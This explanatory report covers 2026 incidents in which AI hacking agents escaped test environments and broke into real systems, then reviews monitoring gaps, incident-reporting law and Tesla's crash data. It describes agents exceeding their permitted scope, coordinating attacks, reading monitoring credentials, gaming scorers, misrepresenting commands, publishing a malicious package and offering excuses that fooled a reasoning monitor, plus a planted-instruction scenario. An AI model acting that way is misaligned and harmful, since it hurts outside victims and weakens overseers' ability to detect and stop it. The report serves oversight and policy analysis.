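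Sabin also reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. They did so less than three hours after the tool raised the July 19 alert. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the monitoring, so a company that tests skilled hacking agents needs to keep its monitoring out of the agents' reach.

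### How Hugging Face caught the agents

Hugging Face found the intruders about a week before OpenAI identified them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security data, and connecting several of these signals revealed the break-in.

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers early on Saturday, July 11. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay in stopping the agents.

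Hugging Face followed its disclosure with a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives a less flattering explanation than the disclosure did. Several security tools had produced signals, but the alerts didn't get the priority they deserved, and nobody connected them while the attack was at its height. Both explanations can be true if Hugging Face connected the signals late. By the end of July 12, the agents had carried out about 94% of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators later reconstructed, although some of those took place outside Hugging Face's systems.

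Hugging Face reconstructed the attack by running AI agents over the logs, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to help because the logs contained real attack code and the models' safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the rest appeared once investigators decoded the attacking agents' traffic.

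### What OpenAI's transcripts revealed

OpenAI's alerts had not shown the scale of the attack. It became clear when two people from METR, the evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

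The transcripts also changed the explanation for the attacks. OpenAI first said the agents were looking for test solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents could already generate the secret codes that count as answers, but they wrote that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check.

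The agents were most likely to cheat when their task was impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A company that can't read every transcript could start its monitoring with the tasks that no model has solved.

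OpenAI found further warning signs when it searched older transcripts after the break-in. During one of the training runs that produced the main model involved in the attack, the model increasingly probed its surroundings when its proper tools were missing or broken, and training sometimes rewarded it for getting results this way. OpenAI had not measured this trend before the break-in.

Transcripts aren't completely reliable evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts it checked, METR found cases, all minor, where an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be right if the log accurately recorded a misleading command, but a reviewer would still need a separate record of what the machine did.

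METR's figures are estimates. Some of the agents' communication was missing from its data, and the transcripts were so long that it had to use AI agents to read much of them, which it describes as often unreliable.

### Anthropic's review finds three incidents in a day

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had done anything similar. The review began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day after finding signs that Claude might have done so. By July 24, it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

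All three happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for Anthropic. Claude had to break into a machine belonging to a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access and put no limits on where Claude could look. The internet was available, however, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

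In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its test. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and fifteen systems installed it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it collected there to get into the company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

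Anthropic told Irregular and tried to tell the three organisations on July 27. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic checks had removed the malicious package, which limited the damage but didn't lead anyone to Anthropic. Without the review, these incidents might never have been detected.

### Why nobody was watching

Anthropic's records had contained evidence of each attack since the day it happened. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had built up its monitoring of Claude's work inside the company but had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests live, but for most, it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

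Sampling works well for measuring how often something common happens, but poorly for finding something rare. Suppose a company reviews a random 5% of its transcripts. If an attack took place in a single run, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. For the incident that involved four runs, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. The sample would miss all six runs behind the three incidents about 74% of the time. Anthropic hasn't said how large its samples were, but anything short of full coverage could miss an incident like these.

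The gap in monitoring followed from the assumption that a test environment containing only fictional companies needs little supervision, because nothing in it can be harmed. This is true only if the environment is sealed, and with few people or programs checking the transcripts, Anthropic was unlikely to learn that it wasn't. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on coding work inside the company rather than on research and tests.

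According to Anthropic, the attacking runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so live monitoring would have had plenty of time to detect them. Even a simple alarm triggered when a supposedly offline machine contacted an outside address could have ended them early.

Anthropic reread months of old transcripts only because OpenAI had published an embarrassing discovery. Sabin notes that Meta has since reported a similar break-in by one of its models.

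### The incident that the review missed

In its haste to notify the victims and the public, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to identify which transcripts to search. The agent overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

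A more thorough search of the same records wouldn't have helped. As in the detection chain, later steps can't recover an incident missed earlier. Anthropic's list contained only three of the four incidents now known.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, most of which had nothing to do with hacking, so that the search no longer depended on knowing which environments were online. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those, which would have taken people about 770 working years at ten minutes per transcript.

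Anthropic's wider search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of the search. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The result also doesn't show how many milder cases there were.

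### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as mostly operational failures. It had wrongly told Claude that there was no internet access, so Claude had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The company was somewhat optimistic because its most recent model had stopped by itself.

By September, after a fuller analysis, Anthropic no longer accepted this explanation. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It also admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

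The evidence against Mythos 5 comes largely from experiments in which researchers restarted the model partway through its transcript with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the attack to copies of the model without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the results had contained clear enough evidence for the model to recognise this.

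The good news from July was also less reassuring than it first seemed. The internal research model had decided to stop its attack, but when researchers reran it from points in its transcript, it usually continued, so the original decision may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The model was much less likely to proceed when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

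Anthropic still doesn't think the incidents reveal a new kind of problem. In its judgement, Claude worked alone, pursued only its assigned task and didn't try to hide anything. The company is assessing its own product, and in September it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

The change matters because the two explanations need different fixes. A purely operational failure ends when engineers close the connection. If the model is also at fault, the next open connection could lead to another attack. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because a model that says it is in a simulation is correct.

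The July announcement was still reasonable. Anthropic published it six days after finding the incidents, when it knew that Claude had broken into real systems but not why. Waiting for the full explanation would have left the victims, and other AI companies with similar tests, uninformed for weeks.

### Would newer monitors have caught the attacks?

Anthropic also ran its newer monitors on the incidents it had disclosed in July.

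| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block an action | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
| Hacking classifiers from the public model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

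The monitor missed the incident that Anthropic considered the most worrying. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this reasoning and concluded that nobody was coming to real harm. Mythos 5 wasn't trying to deceive anyone, as far as Anthropic can tell, but a model's excuses for its own behavior can still mislead a reviewer who reads them.

A monitor can avoid this by relying on facts that the model doesn't supply. For example, the network log records whether a machine has contacted the real PyPI, whatever the model wrote. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions, and to tell the monitor what the exercise allows.

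Monitoring agents' reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating, and OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But this advantage may shrink, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. Both companies tested their monitors on attacks they already understood, so the results are a best case.

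### Why detecting a failure isn't enough

An alert a day before the break-in would have helped OpenAI only if someone had acted on it, and in June someone received an alert and let the test continue. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Ranjit Singh (2026) argues that evidence of a failure has to reach people with the authority to intervene. At OpenAI, the evidence was scattered. A researcher might see odd behaviour in a model's transcript, while a security tool registers suspicious logins and an engineer sees a service that keeps crashing. People could respond sensibly to each of these signs without asking whether the whole test was safe.

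Singh argues that adding monitors or reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because someone who understands one agent's transcript may not see how its discovery helped hundreds of others. He compares OpenAI's decision to restart its tests with the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how NASA came to accept technical problems because it had judged earlier ones manageable. Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to weigh findings from both researchers and security staff before work resumes, to have the power to refuse to let it resume, and to put its reasons in writing.

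OpenAI now gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default from the June test, when responders needed a reason to stop. If staff receive 50 such alerts a week and can't settle one in ten of them in time, they will have to interrupt research five times a week, and they may come under pressure to dismiss alerts more readily.

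The rule also depends on what counts as a false alarm. The responders on June 27 correctly understood that agents were using a message board, but they could have called this strange but harmless. OpenAI is therefore writing a list of behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Anthropic had a related problem when its automated monitors flagged some of Claude's training environments as flawed. Human reviewers dismissed valid flags as false positives, and Claude went on training in those environments. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss.

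An article in Tech Policy Press argues that restrictions on agents work only against failures that someone has predicted, in response to people who would rather restrict agents than monitor them. Both companies mistakenly thought their test environments were sealed, and a company needs monitoring to discover such a mistake. This is true even though Anthropic is probably right that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four of its incidents, and sealing it would have taken less work than reading millions of transcripts.

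Outsiders have so far learned more about the agents than about the people who supervised them. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the company had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. State officials may learn more. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and that attorneys general in other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents could show why on-call staff let the test continue in June.

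## Reporting laws that depend on awareness, and Tesla's crash data

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their agents' break-ins within days of discovering them. Laws in Europe and the United States now require companies to report some AI incidents to a regulator, usually within a set time after the company becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic discovered its April break-in around July 24, so a report due 15 days after awareness would have been due in early August. If the 15 days had run from the break-in itself, the report would have been due by mid-May at the latest. A deadline that runs from awareness therefore doesn't penalise a company for being slow to notice an incident. Tesla has reported crashes under a similar rule since 2021, and its record shows how much such reports depend on what a company's equipment detects.

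### What starts the clock under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, requires the provider of such a system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened.

| Serious incident | Latest time for a report |
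|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other | 15 days after awareness |

These deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report immediately once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. If someone died, it must report as soon as it suspects this. Suppose a provider learns on March 1 that someone suffered serious harm after its software gave their emergency call a low priority. If engineers conclude on March 4 that the software probably contributed, the report is due at once. If they are still unsure, it is due by March 16. The provider may send an incomplete report first, so it doesn't have to finish investigating before it reports.

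Article 73 doesn't define awareness. It applies to serious incidents, which by definition are ones that an AI system directly or indirectly led to, so a provider that knows about the harm but not about its software's role could claim that it isn't yet aware of a serious incident. The 15-day outer limit would then start only when the provider found the causal link, and by that time it would already have to report immediately. It makes more sense to start the 15 days when the provider learns of the harm, because otherwise the limit would add almost nothing to the duty to report immediately.

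The Commission was supposed to publish guidance by August 2, 2025. It released a draft almost eight weeks late, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and took comments until November 7. When it proposed changes to the Act later that month, it still listed the guidance as under preparation, and it apparently has yet to finalise it. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft treats an indirect causal link as enough to require a report, with an incorrect medical analysis as one example. A provider is unlikely to find such a case in its own logs, because the wrong analysis looks like any other output and the injury happens later, in a hospital the provider doesn't run.

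The organisation using a system is often better placed than its provider to notice an incident. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Article 73's deadlines also run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a bank notices an incident and takes 12 days to tell the provider, the provider may have only three days left. This gives providers a good reason to make it easy for customers to report problems.

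The Act also requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically (Article 12) and that providers and deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Six months is sometimes too short. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, when a company that kept logs for only six months could already have deleted the evidence.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

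In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logging and record-keeping, and monitoring by deployers (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Postponed to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
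| Monitoring and incident reporting by providers (Articles 72 and 73) | Applicable since August 2, 2026, but with little practical effect |
| Incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Applicable since August 2, 2025 |

Lawyers have described the middle row differently. Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, counted monitoring and incident reporting among the delayed rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives August 2, 2026, as the start date for everything the Omnibus didn't postpone. The Omnibus postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so as written, both articles apply.

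However, one of the postponed sections determines which systems are high-risk. Until that section applies, Article 73 doesn't seem to bind any providers. The Omnibus also gives the Commission until September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules take effect, to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Pinsent Masons' description is therefore probably right in practice, even if the legal text doesn't quite match it.

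Many systems will stay outside the rules even after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers further copies of the same unchanged model. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to monitor it under the Act. This is unfortunate because, with drift, an old model that nobody updates may need monitoring the most.

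### Break-ins during tests

The duty for general-purpose models matters more at the moment. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. National Law Review notes that the Omnibus didn't postpone this duty. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

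OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, about the break-in at Hugging Face. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report here but may not require one for similar incidents in future. One difficulty is that Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI thought it was running a closed test. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a closed test becomes a real-world one when the agents get out.

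In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the case raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning the companies in late November. If the Act excludes these models, the reporting duty would have a large gap, because companies run their newest models without safeguards mainly in tests.

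### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident:

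- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't clearly fit any of these. Nobody died or was injured, and SB 53 reserves "catastrophic" for risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company might therefore have to report an incident under EU law but not under California law.

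Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that doesn't require actual harm, and it doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to provoke it. Deception is sensible to report, but a developer can report it only after discovering it, and the model has evaded the monitoring that would normally detect it.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version tied reporting to the risk of very large harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the amended act uses California's definition instead. Its deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law, that period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If regulators take "determines" literally, a company could spend weeks investigating a suspected incident before the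 72 hours begin.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

Under a rule based on awareness, finding an incident creates a duty to report it. The report may lead to an investigation, lawsuits and bad press. A company that cares only about its own costs will look for incidents of a certain kind if

B + q × F > R + C

where B is what it saves by fixing the problem early, q is the chance that someone else would expose the problem, F is what that exposure would cost, R is the cost of reporting and C is the cost of finding the incident. Suppose that B is $1 million, R is $2 million and C is $0.5 million. Looking then pays only if q × F is more than $1.5 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, F would have to exceed $30 million. With a 50% chance, $3 million would be enough.

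A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident adds nothing to F, because a company that noticed nothing hasn't missed the deadline. It may even make matters worse by raising R. Fines for late reports don't help unless they also apply to incidents the company failed to notice. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so even if it applied to unnoticed incidents, a 5% chance of exposure would add only $50,000 to the left-hand side.

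Companies do have other reasons to look for incidents. Anthropic widened its search after finding its first break-ins, even though further discoveries could embarrass it, because it wants customers to trust its models and needs to know how they behave. But it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and most companies that use AI have less reason to study how it behaves. They also can't tell how likely an incident is to be exposed, because public databases leave out those that never were.

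### Five ways to make companies look

The most direct solution is a separate duty to monitor. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. A provider that doesn't monitor its system would break the law even if it never becomes aware of an incident. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, Commission officials said AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

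Article 72 requires only monitoring that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. It sets no minimum recall, sample size or time to detect, so a provider could track average accuracy every month and miss the same group of harmed people each time. Under SB 53, which requires less, large developers must publish and follow a plan that covers how they identify critical incidents, but they decide what goes into it.

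**Liability for what a company should have known** would remove the advantage of not looking for incidents. Under US consumer product rules, the Consumer Product Safety Commission already treats a manufacturer as knowing what a reasonable company taking due care would have known. None of the three AI laws applies this standard to its reporting deadline.

The obvious risk is hindsight, since a court that knew about Claude's misrouted requests might easily conclude that Anthropic should have recognised the problem from the first complaints. This kind of liability could also punish good record-keeping, because a company that stores every transcript has far more evidence that it should have noticed a problem than one that stores none. Such liability therefore works best with a duty to keep logs, so that deleting them isn't a defence.

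Audits let outsiders examine a company. The Omnibus gives the AI Office strong powers over certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to keep documents. The Office can also appoint outside auditors, but it doesn't have to inspect anyone regularly, and SB 53 doesn't require audits. METR's six days at OpenAI showed how much a review of existing records can reveal, but an auditor can't learn as much at a company that records very little.

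Whistleblower protections help when an employee notices a problem and managers don't act. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. The EU's AI Act extends general EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. New York's act has no such provisions and leaves the matter to general employment law. Whistleblowers could have helped with OpenAI's June alert, which several people had seen, but not with Anthropic's break-ins, because nobody at Anthropic knew about them.

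Reports from outside a company raise the chance of exposure and make the company aware of the incident. Once a customer sends evidence of a serious incident, the company can hardly claim not to know about it. Anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the authorities, and the European Union now lets the AI Office act on complaints about the systems it supervises. California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from the public. But neither route helps people who don't know that an AI system has harmed them.

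| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to monitor | Yes, but mostly without effect until December 2027 | Large developers must follow their own published plans |
| Liability for what a company should have known | Not in the reporting deadlines | Not in the reporting deadline |
| Audits | At the AI Office's discretion | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for certain staff |
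| Reports from outside | Complaints to authorities | Public reports to the state |

Combining a duty to monitor with regular audits would work best. Without audits, a regulator can't easily tell a company that looked and found nothing from one that barely looked.

### What Tesla has to report

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has more experience with this problem than any AI regulator. In June 2021, its Standing General Order 2021-01 required carmakers to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars or driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. A crash involving driver assistance must be reported if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious, meaning that someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist.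 Until June 2025, a crash also counted as serious if a vehicle needed towing.

Carmakers originally had one day to report a serious crash, and since June 2025 they have had five. The deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA defines notice to include unverified information from the car itself, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story, so a carmaker can't wait until its engineers have confirmed that the system was on. This leaves much less room for argument than "aware" does in the AI Act.

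But the order doesn't require carmakers to build cars that report their own crashes, so a company whose cars send no data learns of a crash only when someone tells it.

### The crashes that Tesla's telemetry missed

Tesla's cars send data, called telemetry, to the company over the mobile phone network. NHTSA examined this data during an investigation of Autopilot that ran from August 2021 to April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. Among the other 467, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings and controls. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another to check whether the recall had worked.

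According to NHTSA's closing document, Tesla doesn't learn of every Autopilot crash, even among severe ones. Tesla receives crash data only if the car has a mobile signal and its antenna survives, and mainly when the crash sets off an airbag or another device with an explosive charge, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA concluded that it couldn't be certain how often cars crash with Autopilot on.

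Many crashes that don't set off an airbag are minor, and carmakers don't have to report them, so this doesn't mean that Tesla failed to report 82% of its crashes. Crashes with pedestrians are more worrying. Tesla has to report them, but hitting a person often doesn't set off the airbags, so Tesla might hear of such a crash only from the driver, the police or the news.

The gap also affects Tesla's safety claims. For the first quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.63 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with a US average of one for every 670,000 miles. Autopilot looks about 11 times as safe in this comparison partly because Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, while the national figure also included less severe ones. If airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes in the national figure, there is one such crash for every 670,000 / 0.18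 = 3.7 million miles, and Autopilot looks about twice as safe. Even that may overstate its safety, because drivers use Autopilot largely on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile.

### Reports that arrived months late

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the timing of Tesla's crash reports. The agency had identified numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes, though most were due within one or five days of Tesla having notice of the crash. Tesla had sent many of these reports in a single batch and the rest over time. According to NHTSA, Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

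NHTSA calls this kind of inquiry an audit query and uses it to check whether a company followed the rules, not whether its cars are defective. The agency wanted to know what caused the delays, how many reports they affected, whether any reports were still missing, and whether the ones it had received were complete.

Tesla's explanation could mean two things. If the cars never sent the data, or it never arrived, Tesla may not have had notice until much later. If the data was on Tesla's servers but the software failed to process it, Tesla had received information about the crashes even though no employee knew about them. Under NHTSA's broad definition, that probably counts as notice, which would make the reports late. A company in the same position under the AI Act would have a better defence, since it could claim it wasn't aware of data that nobody had read.

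The inquiry also shows how a regulator can find problems with a company's detection. By comparing the date of each crash with the date of its report, NHTSA could see a gap of several months without access to Tesla's systems. The Commission's template for serious incidents likewise includes the start date and the date of detection, although it doesn't formally define them, according to Sidhu and colleagues. If companies fill it in carefully, authorities could calculate the time to detection for every reported incident, but not for incidents that a company never found.

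### Why more reports don't mean less safety

NHTSA published its first figures on crashes involving driver assistance systems in June 2022. Carmakers had reported 392 crashes in about ten months, including 273 from Tesla and 90 from Honda. According to press reports at the time, about 830,000 Teslas and six million Hondas with such systems were on US roads. That is 33 reported crashes per 100,000 Teslas and 1.5 per 100,000 Hondas, a ratio of 22 to 1.

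Tesla relied heavily on telemetry to learn of crashes, while Honda said its reports came from unverified statements by customers about whether the system was on. A Honda crash therefore entered the data only if someone contacted the company and mentioned the system.

The number of reports is the number of crashes multiplied by the share that the company detects. If Tesla detected 80% of its reportable crashes and Honda 10%, the estimated true rates would be 41 and 15 per 100,000 cars, and the ratio would fall from 22 to less than 3. These shares are invented, but without the real ones nobody can tell from the published counts which system was safer. Differences in how far people drive with each system, and on which roads, could change the ratio again. NHTSA warned that a carmaker with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

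Tesla can therefore fairly complain when people use these counts to rank carmakers. Donald Trump's transition team reportedly recommended in late 2024 that the government end the reporting requirement, a rule Tesla opposed. Ending it would have removed the misleading comparison along with most of the public evidence about these crashes. NHTSA kept the requirement but narrowed it. The narrower rules make it harder to compare years, because a drop in reports after June 2025 may only mean that carmakers no longer report crashes that qualified solely because a vehicle needed towing.

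A better remedy is to measure how much each company detects. A regulator could take a sample of crashes from police records, find out which ones happened with the system on, and check how many of those the carmaker had already reported. If 100 crashes qualify and the carmaker had reported 45 of them, its recall is about 45%, and the regulator can adjust the carmaker's crash count to match. The regulator would also know which companies were failing to notice their crashes. AI regulators will find this harder, since nobody keeps the equivalent of police records for wrongly rejected job applicants or bad medical advice.

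## How organisations find and close monitoring gaps

An organisation can find out what its monitors miss without police records or a regulator. It can list the ways its AI systems could cause harm, check whether any signal would reveal each one, and test those signals on failures it already knows about. Official bodies in the United States and Japan have published material that helps with making the list, though neither offers a complete procedure.

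### NIST's six kinds of monitoring

AI 800-4, the NIST report by Rao and colleagues, divides monitoring into six categories. The last column gives one difficulty they recorded for each.

| Category | Question | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable sets of correct answers to check against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines |
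| Human factors | Do people get clear, high-quality results? | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Models may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many organisations don't track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any one case |

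The categories help companies spot lopsided coverage. A company may have a dozen monitors for outages and none that shows whether customers understand the answers they get. The number six has no special significance. NIST staff drafted the categories partly by asking three language models for about six, then revised the draft after the workshops.

Human factors made up a larger share of practitioners' workshop comments than of the research papers, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that human factors are underexplored. Sycophancy, which OpenAI had left out of its release tests, falls under human factors.

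Some difficulties affected every category. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, or what to do after finding an anomaly. They also didn't know whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on the market.

The report prescribes no method and leaves open who should monitor, how often, and how to combine automated and human checks. Its evidence couldn't settle those questions because it shows which problems people raised, not which remedies work. The evidence also predates July 2025, and therefore the GTG-1002 campaign and the break-ins by AI agents.

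*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes two planned NIST projects that may produce more guidance. One will update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems. The other will cover misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. A bank whose chatbot misquotes its fees will therefore probably still have to write its own rules.

### Japan's four states

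The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sorts AI systems into four states according to their observability and controllability. Observability is how well an organisation can follow what a system is doing and why. Controllability is how well the organisation can stop or limit the system's behaviour when something goes wrong.

| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
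|---|---|---|
| Observable | Ideal: staff can find the faulty part and isolate it | Limited control: staff can see the fault but can't contain it |
| Unobservable | Limited observation: staff can stop the system but can't tell which part is at fault, so they stop too much | Unmanaged: staff can neither see the fault nor contain it |

In one of the institute's invented scenarios, one company supplies a language model, another adapts it, and a third uses it in a call centre to answer customers from a database of frequently asked questions. An attacker hides an instruction in one of the database's documents, and the assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free. Word spreads on social media, and returned goods overwhelm the warehouse. The model's developer says the model is working normally, and the company that adapted it finds nothing wrong in its logs. Both may be right, since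 the fault is in a document. The third company can't find the cause and suspends its use of AI.

In the ideal version, monitoring detects the suspicious edit at once and the assistant switches to a backup copy of the documents. The scenario illustrates well how a fault can fall outside any one supplier's responsibility, but it makes detection look too easy. Companies sometimes make returns free, so a monitor needs some way to tell a new policy from an attack. The institute envisages an AI "incident judge" that works out causes and chooses what to isolate. Requiring a named employee to approve every change to the documents would also have helped, and any company could introduce that rule now.

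The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) states that it isn't a list of best practices. The four states are too coarse to describe a whole system, because staff may notice an outage within minutes but never notice a polite wrong answer. They work better when an organisation applies them to one kind of failure at a time.

### A coverage table for a bank's assistant

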